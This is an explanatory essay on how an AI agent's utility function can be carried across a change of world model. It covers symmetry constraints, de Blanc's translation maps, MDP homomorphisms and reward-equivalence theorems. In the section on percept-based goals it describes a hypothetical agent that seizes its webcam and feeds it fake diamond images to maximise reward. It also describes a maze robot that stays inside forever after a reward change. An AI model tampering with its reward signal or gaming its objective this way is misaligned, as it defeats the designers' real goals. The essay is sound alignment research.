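# Invariance and equivariance constraints on how an AI's values may change

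## Why a change of world model forces a change in stated values

An artificial agent that plans ahead needs a *world model*, which represents the possible states of the world and how they change. It also needs some measure of how good each state is, usually a *utility function*, which assigns every state a number. Designers can only write that function in terms of the model's *ontology*, meaning the kinds of states, objects and distinctions it contains. When the agent replaces its model with a better one, the old function may no longer apply to anything. Writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, call this an *ontological crisis*. People have these crises too. *Ontological Crisis*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and whose goals then seem obsolete or even nonsensical.

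Before it can plan again, the agent needs a *value update*, a step that turns the utility function over the old model, M0, into one over the new model, M1. If M1 has a million states, any list of a million numbers is a utility function over it, and almost none of those lists has anything to do with the original goal. One family of proposals narrows the choice with symmetry conditions, which require an *admissible* update to leave certain things unchanged or to change them in step with the model. Few people have proposed such conditions for this purpose, and much of the mathematics comes from physics, image recognition and statistics. The hope is that a symmetry condition could separate admissible updates from inadmissible ones without anyone first having to list the right values, but whether it can is an open question.

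### How a goal loses its meaning

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) shows the difficulty with a seemingly simple goal, keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. The agent starts with a classical model of physics, in which temperature depends on the movement of atoms. Its designer can therefore write a short program that takes a list of atoms and their velocities, averages their kinetic energies and scores the result. Then the agent adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not fundamental or even clearly defined. The new ontology may not include them at all. The scoring program no longer works because it needs a list of atoms and velocities, which the quantum model doesn't contain.

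The old utility function U0 takes a state of M0 and returns a number. It is undefined for states of M1, which is different from rating them as bad or neutral.

Quantum theory can define temperature by how a system's entropy changes with its energy. This definition agrees with the kinetic one for a warm gas, but not for a crystal near absolute zero, where the particles keep some kinetic energy (called zero-point motion) however cold the crystal gets. The designer was thinking of warm rooms, where the two definitions give the same answer, so U0 doesn't determine which one the goal was about.

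De Blanc argues that an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful, but that an ontology learned from experience may be incomprehensible to the programmer who has to write the goal. As a compromise, he proposes writing the goal over a simple, hand-made ontology and translating it when the agent adopts a new one. *Ontology identification*, a LessWrong page on the open problem of finding a goal's objects inside an agent's model, points out that discovering a more computationally efficient way to represent the same things would probably cause problems for the goal long before a revolution in physics did.

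### Two ways round the problem

The agent's *percepts*, such as the stream of bits from its camera, keep the same format whatever the agent believes about the world. So a designer could define utility over sequences of percepts and never have to update it. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, works this way. It considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions affect its inputs, and acts to maximise what arrives in its reward channel.

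De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes that the agent may try to manipulate. The running example in *Ontology identification* is an agent that should turn as much matter as possible into diamond. If its utility depends on webcam pictures of diamonds, it will do best by building something that seizes the webcam and shows it pictures. Choosing a different picture as the target would not help, because two worlds that produce the same percepts get the same utility by definition. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer real diamonds to convincing fakes.

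Alternatively, an agent may be unable to abandon its ontology. This happens if its prior (the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before seeing evidence) and its utility function cover the same set of possible worlds, because the agent then has no hypotheses outside that ontology. Strange data will either confuse it more and more or, if its hypotheses are rich enough, lead it to an elaborate explanation in the old terms. Either way, the utility function still applies, so strictly speaking there is no crisis.

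*Ontology identification* describes a different failure, using an agent called "AIXI-atomic". The agent's only hypotheses are simulated universes of classical atoms, and its utility function measures diamond by counting carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. In the real, quantum universe, its simplest explanation of quantum experiments will be that an enormous computer somewhere, built from classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent will then try to maximise diamond in the imagined universe around that computer, with unpredictable effects on ordinary matter. It would behave the same way if it believed in quarks but did not care about any universe that contained them.

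This example also weakens de Blanc's reason for rejecting fixed ontologies. AIXI-atomic can still predict the experiments well, because classical atoms can make up a computer and that computer can simulate the physics the atomic model leaves out. But its goal is no longer connected to the diamonds its designers meant.

An agent that predicts with a new model, M1, but evaluates outcomes only in its original model, M0, still needs a value update. To evaluate a prediction, it must first turn a state of M1 into a state of M0. This requires a *translation map*, written φ, and the value update is now part of specifying that map. Asking the programmers raises a similar problem, because the agent must first find them. If its goal system describes programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it cannot identify them.

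### Invariance and equivariance

A heating controller shows what makes an update correct. It records the room's temperature in Celsius and has the utility function U(x) = −(x − 20)², which is highest at 20. If the readings are switched to Fahrenheit and the function stays the same, the controller will aim for 20 °F, or about −7 °C. The correct new function converts a Fahrenheit reading y back to Celsius before applying the old function, which gives −(y − 68)²/3.24. The preferred reading moves from 20 to 68, as the conversion formula requires. This is an example of *equivariance*, which means that when the input is transformed, the output changes in a matching, specified way. The best position of the unnumbered dial on the wall doesn't change, which is an example of *invariance*, where the output stays the same when the input is transformed.

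Mathematicians draw equivariance as a square. The controller with its Celsius readings is at the top left. Moving right means picking the best reading, and moving down means converting to Fahrenheit. There are two routes to the bottom right corner. Picking first gives 20°C, which converts to 68°F. Converting the readings and the utility function first, then picking, also gives 68°F. The diagram *commutes* if both routes always give the same result. For a general value update, the downward arrows represent the change of model, and the horizontal arrows represent whatever the agent does with its values, such as ranking outcomes or choosing an act.

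Changes of temperature scale have the form x ↦ ax + b, where a > 0. They form a *symmetry group*, a set of reversible transformations that contains the identity (which changes nothing), the inverse of each member and every composition of members. For example, converting Fahrenheit to Celsius is the inverse of converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and going from Celsius to Fahrenheit and then to kelvin is a composition.

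A group sorts states into *orbits*, each containing all the states that the group can turn into one another. Suppose the room has two heaters, A and B, each on or off, and the group consists of the identity and the swap of A with B. The four states fall into three orbits: both on, both off, and the pair "only A on" and "only B on". A utility function that is invariant under the swap must give the two states in that pair the same value.

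The utility function over readings should be equivariant under changes of scale, and the choice of dial position should be invariant. A suitable change of scale can turn 20 into any other number, so all readings belong to a single orbit under the full group of scale changes. A utility function that was invariant under that group would be constant, and the controller would rate every room temperature the same. Treating heaters A and B as interchangeable is harmless if they stand side by side but wrong if B is in the nursery. This example illustrates the main objection to the whole approach, which is that whoever picks the group may already have decided which distinctions matter.

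### Relabelling, refinement and replacement

How much a symmetry condition can do depends on what happened to the model.

In a *relabelling*, the states of M1 correspond one to one with those of M0, and the dynamics and observations are the same under new names. The move to Fahrenheit is an example. Given the correspondence φ from new states to old, the update is U1(s) = U0(φ(s)), so each new state gets the value of the old state it corresponds to. De Blanc's first requirement on φ is that it depend only on the structure of the two models, not on their labels. This is an equivariance condition on the whole procedure, because renaming the new states before the update must give the same result as renaming them after it. But if the owner of the two heaters prefers A for sentimental reasons, and the model treats A and B exactly alike, we cannot tell from structure alone which heater in the relabelled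 model is A.

*Refinement* splits one old state or object into several. Suppose an agent that values carbon learns about neutrons and finds that some carbon atoms, carbon-14, have two more of them than the common kind. Its old goal does not specify whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts. The formula U0(φ(s)) gives both isotopes full value because φ maps both to "carbon", but this adds a decision that the old goal did not contain. Symmetry does not settle the question either. The isotopes differ in mass, and carbon-14 decays, so no relabelling that respects the physics can exchange them, and an invariance condition does not constrain their relative value. *Ontology identification* compares the case to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once people see minds as assemblies of parts, they find that some creatures have only some of the parts. If they then redefine "person" in terms of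 parts, they decide how much those creatures matter, perhaps without noticing.

In a *replacement*, old states have no clear counterpart in the new model. The quantum agent faces this problem with classical atoms, and perhaps the believer who loses faith does too. Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticises the usual examples because it seems moderately obvious how people would want to resolve them. Relativity provides a less obvious case. An agent might have a goal about everything that happens after the present moment. In Newton's physics all observers share the same present, but in Einstein's the present depends on the observer's motion. If two copies of the agent pass each other at 30 kilometres a second along the line to the Andromeda galaxy, their "present" moments there differ by about 250 years. The copies have the same goal but disagree about which events it covers,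 and nothing in the original Newtonian goal favours either copy's answer.

*Extension & Universality* (srconstantin, 2015) gives an early, informal version of the symmetry idea. It proposes that an agent should want only those changes of ontology that, when projected back onto the old ontology, leave its optimal choices the same. This is an invariance condition on choices, like the one on the dial. It is sufficient for relabelling. For refinement, it preserves the choices the agent could already describe but doesn't determine those it couldn't, such as which isotope to use. For replacement, it can't be applied until someone defines "projected", which again requires a translation map. srconstantin concedes that the post's statements still need to be made precise.

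Taking small steps can make the demand easier to meet. A companion post, srconstantin's *What's a good ontology?* (2015), treats goals as relative to an ontology and suggests building each new ontology from the previous one. It takes from de Blanc the idea that a small change in ontology should yield a near-isomorphism (an almost perfect structural match) between utility functions. De Blanc argues that M0 and M1 should resemble each other because both model the same reality and each should resemble it. That is plausible for a single step, but small mismatches can add up over a long chain of near-isomorphisms, and the last utility function may be very different from the first.

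One commenter under jimrandomh's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* (2011) agreed that the problem was important, but thought that choosing and upgrading an ontology raised so many hard philosophical questions that looking for specific algorithms was doomed or at least highly premature. A symmetry condition is more modest than an algorithm, since it can rule out an update without producing one. De Blanc tried to provide both a condition and an algorithm, with a method that computes φ by making two small finite models match as closely as possible.

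## Carrying a utility function across by matching the structure of two models

The agent in de Blanc's paper has a fixed body, so the sets of signals it can send to its motors and receive from its sensors stay the same when its world model changes. States in the old and new models may have nothing else in common, so de Blanc matches them by comparing how each state responds to actions and what the sensors show in it.

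### The models and the map

He works with *finite state models*. At each time step the agent picks an action, the model moves to one of finitely many hidden states, and the sensors produce a symbol. A model with n states has one n × n *transition matrix* Tˣ for each action x, and a single *output matrix* A. Column j of Tˣ lists the probabilities of the next states when the agent takes action x in state j. Column j of A lists the probabilities of the sensor symbols in state j.

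The translation map φ takes each state of M1 to a probability distribution over the states of M0. It is a matrix with a row for each old state and a column for each new one, and every column adds up to 1. The new utility function is U1 = U0∘φ, so each new state gets the average of the old utilities, weighted by the probabilities in its column. If φ sends a new state to an old state with utility 10 with probability 0.7 and to one with utility 0 with probability 0.3, the new state has utility 7. Choosing φ is hard, but computing U1 from it is simple. As in any linear translation between ontologies, doubling U0 doubles U1.

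De Blanc has three requirements for φ:

1. It should depend only on structure, not on labels.
2. If the models are isomorphic, meaning the same apart from the names of their states, φ should be an isomorphism. That is a one-to-one matching of states that preserves every transition and sensor probability.
3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism.

An agent has little reason to adopt a model that differs from its old one only in names, so near-isomorphism is the case that matters in practice. Later work on natural latents, concepts that any accurate model should contain, is an attempt to better justify de Blanc's hope that models of the same reality will match.

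### Scoring a match

De Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not be a true inverse of φ. With both maps, the agent can use either model to simulate the other. To predict what action x does in a new state, it can translate the state into M0 with φ, apply T0ˣ and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The combined matrix φ⁻¹T0ˣφ should be close to M1's matrix, T1ˣ. The sensors should also agree, so A0φ should be close to A1. The same conditions apply with the models swapped.

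He measures closeness by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which compares a true distribution p with an approximation q by adding up p·log(p/q) over all outcomes. It is zero when the two agree, and it grows without limit as q gives less and less probability to something that happens under p. If D stands for the sum of these divergences over the columns of two matrices, φ and φ⁻¹ should minimise

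Σₓ D(T1ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T0ˣφ) + D(A1 ‖ A0φ) + Σₓ D(T0ˣ ‖ φT1ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A0 ‖ A1φ⁻¹).

The formula above follows the paper's prose. The formula printed in the paper has φ⁻¹A0φ in place of A0φ and φA1φ⁻¹ in place of A1φ⁻¹. The printed products make no sense, because A0 and A1 produce sensor symbols, while φ and φ⁻¹ only translate states.

A commenter on the forum post about de Blanc's paper asked why he had chosen this divergence. It is not symmetric, and the commenter wondered whether an agent using it would behave oddly as it changed ontologies. The asymmetry does not favour either model, because exchanging M0 and M1 only exchanges φ and φ⁻¹ and leaves the total score the same. But the order of p and q matters, as de Blanc's test case shows.

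### The corridor

In the test case, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and stays put if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U0 is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Then it learns that the corridor has five locations. The natural answer is that it should still go to the right end, though de Blanc allows that stopping one step short might be defensible.

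He searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the score. The search found several local optima, and the best result of 10 runs gave this φ:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

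Each end maps to the matching end, and the new middle location maps about equally to the two old interior locations. U1 is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as we would expect.

This goal was easy to translate because the sensors identify the right end in both models. If the agent had wanted to stand at old location 3, the same φ would have given new location 4 a utility of 1 and the new middle a utility of 0.496. The old goal gives no reason to value the middle about half as much as location 4.

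No map could have made the two corridors match exactly, because a step left can lead to four places in the five-location corridor but only three in the four-location one. In M1, for example, a step left from the middle always leads to location 2. The route through M0 gives that outcome a probability of only about 0.355, which adds 1.04 to the score. If de Blanc had put the approximation first and the true distribution second, any probability given to an impossible outcome would have made the score infinite, and every map would have failed. That justifies his order, although other measures, such as squared differences, would also have produced a finite score.

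De Blanc says that φφ⁻¹ and φ⁻¹φ are both close to identity matrices, so the agent can nearly recover its initial information after mapping from one ontology to the other. Only φφ⁻¹ is fairly close to the identity, once one printed entry is corrected. The 0.137 in its first row and third column must be a mistake, because it makes the probabilities in that column add up to 1.136, and multiplying the printed maps gives 0.001 instead. Under φ⁻¹φ, the new middle location returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, and otherwise almost always ends up at one of its neighbours.

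An agent that wanted to stand at the right end would still want to after switching from M0 to M1 and back. But if it had wanted to stand at old location 3, it would now assign a utility of about 0.86 to that location and 0.13 to location 2. The method therefore lacks path independence, which constraints modelled on gauge symmetry would require.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large ontologies. He also leaves open what to do when the agent gets new sensors or motors, when the models use time steps of different sizes, or when their states are continuous.

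### What structure cannot tell apart

Matching structure has a deeper limit that the corridor example could not show. An *automorphism* of a model is a relabelling of its states that leaves all its dynamics and observations unchanged. The corridor's only automorphism is the identity, because the sensors identify the left end and every other location is a different number of steps from it.

Suppose that a rule for choosing φ depends only on structure and always gives a single answer, and let g be an automorphism of M1. Relabelling the new states by g gives back exactly the same model, so the rule must give the same φ. But names are irrelevant, so the rule must also give the original map with its labels changed to match. Both can hold only if φ∘g = φ. It follows that

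U1(g(s)) = U0(φ(g(s))) = U0(φ(s)) = U1(s).

The new utility function gives the same value to any two states that g exchanges, whatever the old goal was. Similarly, an automorphism of M0 forces φ to spread probability evenly over each orbit of old states, so any preference within an orbit is lost in the average.

If M0 and M1 are isomorphic, de Blanc's second requirement makes φ an isomorphism, so φ has a true inverse. Applying that inverse to both sides of φ∘g = φ shows that g is the identity. The first two requirements therefore contradict each other for any model with an automorphism other than the identity.

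For example, suppose an agent is in one of two identical-looking rooms. It can "stay" or "switch", and its sensors always show the same thing. In M0 the rooms are A and B, with utility 1 in A and 0 in B. In M1 the rooms are C and D, with the same transitions and observations. One isomorphism matches C with A and D with B, and the other matches C with B and D with A. Both reproduce all the transitions and observations, so both get a perfect score of zero, but they give the agent opposite preferences. The only map that treats C and D alike, and A and B alike, is the average of the two. It gives both C and D a utility of 1/2, so the agent no longer cares which room it is in.

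This average does poorly on De Blanc's score. If both maps send every room to a half-and-half mixture, the agent cannot predict the result of staying or switching, and the score is 8·ln 2, or about 5.5. A hill-climbing program should therefore end up near one of the two isomorphisms. Which one would depend on the random starting values, so the algorithm satisfies the second requirement by violating the first.

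The programmer may care about the difference between C and D even though the agent's observations can't distinguish them. If an automorphism exchanges two states, any sequence of actions produces the same distribution of observations from either. Castro and Panangaden call this relation trace equivalence in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. But de Blanc rejected goals about percepts because designers care about the world behind the sensors, and the programmer may know something about the rooms that neither model contains, for instance that one of them is hers.

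### Breaking the tie

Researchers who design neural networks with built-in symmetries have run into the same obstacle. Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2023) prove in *Symmetry Breaking and Equivariant Neural Networks* that the output of an equivariant function always keeps every symmetry of its input. They trace the idea to the physicist Pierre Curie, who wrote in 1894 that the symmetries of causes reappear in their effects. For example, an equivariant network that predicts the links in a graph must assign the same neighbours to any two nodes that an automorphism can exchange. De Blanc's first requirement makes the value update equivariant under relabelling, so the theorem also applies to the update.

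Exact symmetry can matter even where it is rare. Kaba and Ravanbakhsh show that, for finite groups acting on lists of real numbers, symmetric inputs have measure zero, so an input drawn at random from a continuous distribution will almost never be symmetric. They add that this result is little help when the data are discrete or when symmetric cases are common for some special reason. Designers of world models may also want symmetry. *Toward Compositional Generalization in Object-Oriented World Modeling* (Zhao, Kong and colleagues, 2022) treats scenes that contain different objects as versions of one problem, so that a model can handle combinations it has never seen. A goal about one particular object would be lost in a translation that used only what those scenes have in common.

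Near-symmetry also causes trouble. Suppose each room has a flickering lamp. In M0 the agent sees the lamp lit 51% of the time in A, the valuable room, and 49% of the time in B. If M1 gives 51% for C and 49% for D, the only isomorphism matches C with A. If better data change those figures to 49% and 51%, the only isomorphism matches D with A, and the agent's preference reverses because of a two-point change in an estimate. Kaba and Ravanbakhsh prove that if a function's output can change by at most k times as much as its input, a nearly symmetric input forces a nearly symmetric output. Here the inputs differ by 0.02 and the utilities by 1, so k must be at least 50. A rule with a much smaller k would leave the agent almost indifferent between the rooms.

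As a remedy, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh propose *relaxed equivariance*, which lets the function return any one of several symmetric answers. That suits many problems in physics, such as a beam under pressure from above, which has to buckle but can do so in different directions. *Equivariant Flow Matching for Symmetry-Breaking Bifurcation Problems* (2025) handles such cases with a network that learns a symmetric probability distribution over the possible outcomes. But a distribution that gives each matching of the rooms a probability of one half is no better than de Blanc's random starting values, because the programmer meant one particular room and picking the other would be a mistake.

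It is safer for the agent to keep all the tied answers. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (2024) argues for functions that return a set of outputs and are equivariant as sets, with a further step to pick one member. Applied to the rooms, the set would contain both isomorphisms, and the agent would know that it needs one more fact from outside the structure of the two models. It could ask the programmer or use its memory. If it knew that it was in A when it adopted M1, and M1 places it in C, then C corresponds to A.

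*Finding Symmetry Breaking Order Parameters with Euclidean Neural Networks* (2020) shows that the gradients of a training loss can recover the form of the information a network is missing, using the example of a network trained to deform a square into a rectangle. But this method requires the target output. In a value update, the target would be the correct new utility function, which is what the agent is trying to find.

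### Homomorphisms and bisimulation

De Blanc's map has older and more general relatives in the theory of *Markov decision processes*, or MDPs. An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward for each action in each state, and usually a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, wanted to shrink large MDPs without changing their solutions. They defined an *MDP homomorphism*, a map from a detailed model to a simpler one that preserves transitions and rewards. If M1 is the detailed model, M0 the simple one and f the map between their states, the conditions are:

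- The probability that action a leads from f(s) to an old state t equals the total probability that a leads from s to any of the new states that f sends to t.
- The reward for a in f(s) equals the reward for a in s.

The full definition also allows the names of actions to change from state to state. In a square grid with the goal in the north-east corner, going east from one cell can then match going north from its mirror image.

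If both conditions hold, the optimal policy (the best rule for choosing actions) in the simple model carries over to an optimal policy in the detailed one. When refining a model, a designer who has a map that satisfies the condition on transitions can use the second condition to define the new rewards, and the old optimal policy will still be optimal. This is a precise case in which a change of ontology meets srconstantin's demand that the agent's optimal choices stay the same.

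The condition on transitions is strict. In the carbon example, the obvious map sends both isotopes to "carbon". But carbon-14 decays into nitrogen with a probability of about 0.00012 a year and carbon-12, the common kind, doesn't decay, so they move to other old states with different probabilities and the map is not a homomorphism. Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, limit the damage from such mismatches. The loss from using the simple model's best policy is at most

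2/(1 − γ) · (Kr + γ/(1 − γ) · δ · Kp/2),

where Kr is the largest error in the rewards, Kp is the largest total error in the transition probabilities from any one state, and δ is the range of rewards in the simple model. For the isotopes, with yearly steps, rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and the old model's carbon behaving like carbon-12, the loss is at most about 0.02 out of a possible 10.

That is very little, but the calculation sets Kr to zero because it copies the old rewards, and so assumes that carbon-14 deserves full value. The bound shows that the old plan serves the translated goal well, but it does not show whether the translation was right.

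Sorg and Singh (2009), in *Transfer via Soft Homomorphisms*, came closest to de Blanc's method, two years before him. They wanted to reuse what an agent had learned in one task to speed up learning in another. Like de Blanc, they mapped each new state to a probability distribution over old ones. In his notation, their conditions are T0ˣφ = φT1ˣ for every action and R1 = R0φ for the rewards. These equations are linear in φ and need no second map. If a solution exists, their method always finds one in polynomial time. They solved problems with up to 65,536 new states and eight old ones in minutes.

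The reward equation has the same form as de Blanc's U1 = U0∘φ, but Sorg and Singh use it differently. They take both reward functions as given and use them to find φ, while de Blanc finds φ first and uses it to calculate the new utilities. In the two-room example, every mixture of the two isomorphisms satisfies Sorg and Singh's transition equations, including the half-and-half one. The reward equation rules out every mapping except the one that matches C with A, but only if the agent already knows that room C has reward 1 and room D has reward 0, which an agent in an ontological crisis does not know.

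Sorg and Singh note that their guarantees fail when the reward function changes, and suggest replacing the reward condition with a condition on some other feature of the MDP. De Blanc's sensor terms provide such a condition. They help in the corridor, where the sensors mark the ends, but not in the two rooms, where the sensors give the same reading everywhere.

*Bisimulation*, the idea behind de Blanc's score, is usually a relation between states. Two states of an MDP are *bisimilar* if every action brings the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each class of bisimilar states. Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions*, trace the idea to work around 1980 on systems without probabilities or rewards, and describe the addition of rewards in 2003 as a minor modification.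 But rewards make a major difference to a value update. Without them, the two rooms are bisimilar, and a model that merges bisimilar states contains only one room. Rewards keep the rooms separate only because someone has already specified which room is worth more.

The choice remains even if the initial grouping of states is based on something other than rewards. The algorithm in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) accepts any initial grouping and splits the groups only as far as the dynamics require. A and B end up in the same group exactly when they start in the same group.

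Exact bisimulation is also fragile, because a slight change in one probability can make two equivalent states inequivalent, as Ferns, Castro and colleagues (2012) point out in *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes*. They replace the yes-or-no relation with a distance that adds the difference in immediate reward to a discounted measure of how far apart the next states are. Similar states then get a small distance instead of counting as different, but calculating it takes a lot of computation. Their exact method worked on a model of 64 states and failed on one of 100. The distance also depends on the rewards, so an agent cannot use it to compare new states until it has assigned them rewards.

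More recent work on symmetry in MDPs mostly makes the same assumption. In *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020), van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues train agents to balance a pole on a cart. Their network treats a pole falling left as the mirror image of one falling right, and it learns faster than an ordinary network. This works because the reward is the same on both sides and the designer chose the reflection in advance. If something fragile stood to the left of the cart, the reflection would no longer preserve what the designer cared about. *ASPECT* (2026), which transfers skills between tasks, also requires both equal rewards and equal transitions for an exact match. *Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes* (2021) looks for symmetries of the dynamics alone, but these can map a state to one of very different value.

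An agent can at least check its models for such symmetries before it trusts a translation. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran, in *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that finding them is as hard as deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic, a problem that existing software handles well in the average case. For a value update, the search should leave out the new rewards because the agent doesn't have them yet. If an automorphism exchanges two new states, no rule that depends only on structure can rank one above the other.

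The reward conditions in this literature are also stricter than necessary for a value update. They require rewards to be equal in the two models, but doubling every reward leaves the agent's best policy unchanged.

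## Which reward functions count as the same goal

Many changes to a reward function, such as doubling every reward, leave the agent's behaviour unchanged. A rule that an agent's values must "stay the same" is incomplete unless it specifies which of these changes to ignore.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if an agent ranks gambles by their expected utility, then U and aU + b, with a > 0, produce the same ranking, and only such *positive affine* changes preserve it. If two utility functions over M0 differ by a positive affine change, their translations into M1 under a value update should too. De Blanc's map meets this requirement because each column of φ adds up to 1, so (aU0 + b)∘φ = a(U0∘φ) + b.

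When rewards arrive at every step, adding a constant to each one doesn't change which behavior is best if the process never ends, because every possible future gains the same total. If the process can end, the agent may gain by prolonging it. A robot that gets −1 for every step it spends in a maze will hurry to the exit, but if its designer adds 2 to each reward, it will get +1 per step and stay inside forever.

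### Shaping and redistribution

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a large family of harmless changes, known as *potential shaping*. The designer picks any function h that gives each state a number, its potential, and replaces the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′. It helps to think of h as height. The agent earns the (discounted) height of each place when it arrives and pays the height back when it leaves. Along an endless path these payments cancel in pairs, and only −h(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The agent can't change where it starts, so the best policy stays the best. If the process can end, the final states must have potential 0, which rules out the bonus that kept the robot in the maze.

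Nothing in this calculation involves the probabilities of the transitions. Shaping therefore preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, add a second family, *S′-redistribution*, where S′ stands for the uncertain next state. It changes the rewards for the possible next states but keeps their average:

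E[R′(s, a, S′)] = E[R(s, a, S′)] for every s and a.

The average uses the model's transition probabilities. If two successors are equally likely and bring rewards of 1 and 0, redistribution can replace these with −9 and 10, because both pairs average 0.5. It can also assign any reward to a transition that has zero probability under the model.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for given dynamics and a given discount factor, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of shaping, redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other.

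A looser standard requires only that the optimal policies stay the same. Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 have the same best action as rewards of 10, 0 and 9. But if a better world model shows that the first action is impossible, the two reward functions have different best actions. srconstantin's proposal to preserve the agent's optimal choices uses this standard, which is risky when a new world model may rule out the best option.

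### What behaviour and comparisons leave open

Skalse and colleagues ask how much of a person's reward function an algorithm could recover from unlimited data. They use the *invariance partition*. Let f be any procedure that computes something from a reward function, such as its optimal policies. The partition groups R and R′ together exactly when f(R) = f(R′). Anyone who sees only the output of f can identify the group, but not which reward function in it produced the output. In a value update, the old model's verdicts serve as the data.

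Their catalogue includes the *Q-function*, which gives the expected total reward for taking an action in a state and then following a given policy.

| Data | What the data leave undetermined |
|---|---|
| Q-function | Redistribution |
| Choices of an agent for which better actions are exponentially more likely | Redistribution and shaping |
| All optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
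| Noisy comparisons of fragments of paths | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| Exact ranking of fragments of paths | Rewards for impossible transitions, positive scaling and, in some environments, any change that preserves zero and the order of the rewards |
| Preferences between gambles over whole paths | Positive scaling, shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and rewards for unreachable transitions |

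The last row is von Neumann and Morgenstern's rule again. Shaping with equal potential in all starting states adds the same constant to every path's total, which is the b in aU + b.

Noisy comparisons reveal more about a reward function than exact ones. In the usual model of noise, the probability of choosing a fragment is proportional to exp(β × its total reward). Suppose β is 1 and a person compares a single transition with an empty fragment, whose total is 0. If they prefer the transition 73% of the time, its reward must be ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. A perfect judge would prefer it every time, whether its reward was 1 or 100. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

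Even an exact ranking of outcomes may not be enough to find the best policy. Suppose one action gives a guaranteed reward of 2, another gives 0 or 3 with equal probability, and the episode ends after either one. The guaranteed reward is better because the gamble averages 1.5. Raising the 3 to 5 doesn't change the ranking of outcomes, but the gamble now averages 2.5 and is the better choice.

Most of the other data in the catalogue are enough to find an optimal policy, as long as the world model doesn't change.

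### Why sameness depends on the world model

In the earlier example, the two successors have rewards of 1 and 0, or −9 and 10 after redistribution. If the first successor is 90% likely under M1, the original rewards average 0.9 and the redistributed ones average −7.1. An agent that can decline the gamble and receive 0 should accept it under M0 with either reward function. Under M1, it should accept with the original rewards but decline with the redistributed ones.

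Skalse and colleagues show in Theorem 4.2 that the disagreement has no limit. For any reward function R, any old and new dynamics, and any target L(s, a), some redistribution of R under the old dynamics has an expected reward of exactly L(s, a) under the new dynamics, for every state and action where the two dynamics differ. For each such state and action, the redistributed rewards must satisfy two linear equations, one for the old average and one for the new. These equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are linearly independent. In the example, rewards of 124.875 and −123.875 still average 0.5 under M0, but they average 100 under M1.

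Skalse and Abate measure how much two reward functions differ with a distance from 0 to 1. It is 0 when the two functions rank all policies the same way, and 1 between a non-trivial reward function and its negative. They prove that reward functions that are equivalent under an environment's original dynamics can be up to 1 apart after the dynamics change, even if the change is slight and affects only one state.

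That result allows rewards of any size, and slight changes in probability need enormous rewards to lower the average much. If the first successor's probability rises only to 51%, an average of −7.1 requires rewards of −379.5 and 380.5. If all rewards must lie between −10 and 10, the lowest possible average is 0.31, compared with 0.51 for the original pair. A cap on rewards therefore protects against small corrections to a model, but not against large ones.

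More verdicts also help identify the rewards. Someone who knows that the gamble is worth 0.5 at even odds and 0.9 when the first successor is 90% likely can solve for the two rewards, 1 and 0. Skalse and colleagues likewise suggest combining data from several environments. For a value update, this means asking the designer about worlds that are false according to M0, as well as the one that is true according to it.

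Shaping and redistribution behave differently under a translation map. Suppose φ sends each new state to a single old one, and each new transition gets the reward of the corresponding old transition. Shaping the old rewards with h then shapes the new ones with h∘φ, so goals that differ only by shaping remain equivalent. Redistributing the old rewards is harmless in M1 if φ also preserves transition probabilities, as Ravindran and Barto's homomorphisms do. If it doesn't, two versions of the old goal that were equivalent in M0 can have different optimal policies in M1.

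Shaping can fail when the discount factor changes. If the designer shapes the reward with γ but the agent discounts with γ₂, the shaping terms no longer cancel. Every later visit to a state s adds a leftover term proportional to (γ − γ₂)h(s), and since h can be any function, these terms can outweigh the original reward. Skalse and Abate prove that any difference in discount factor can again produce the maximum distance, unless the agent's actions don't affect what happens next.

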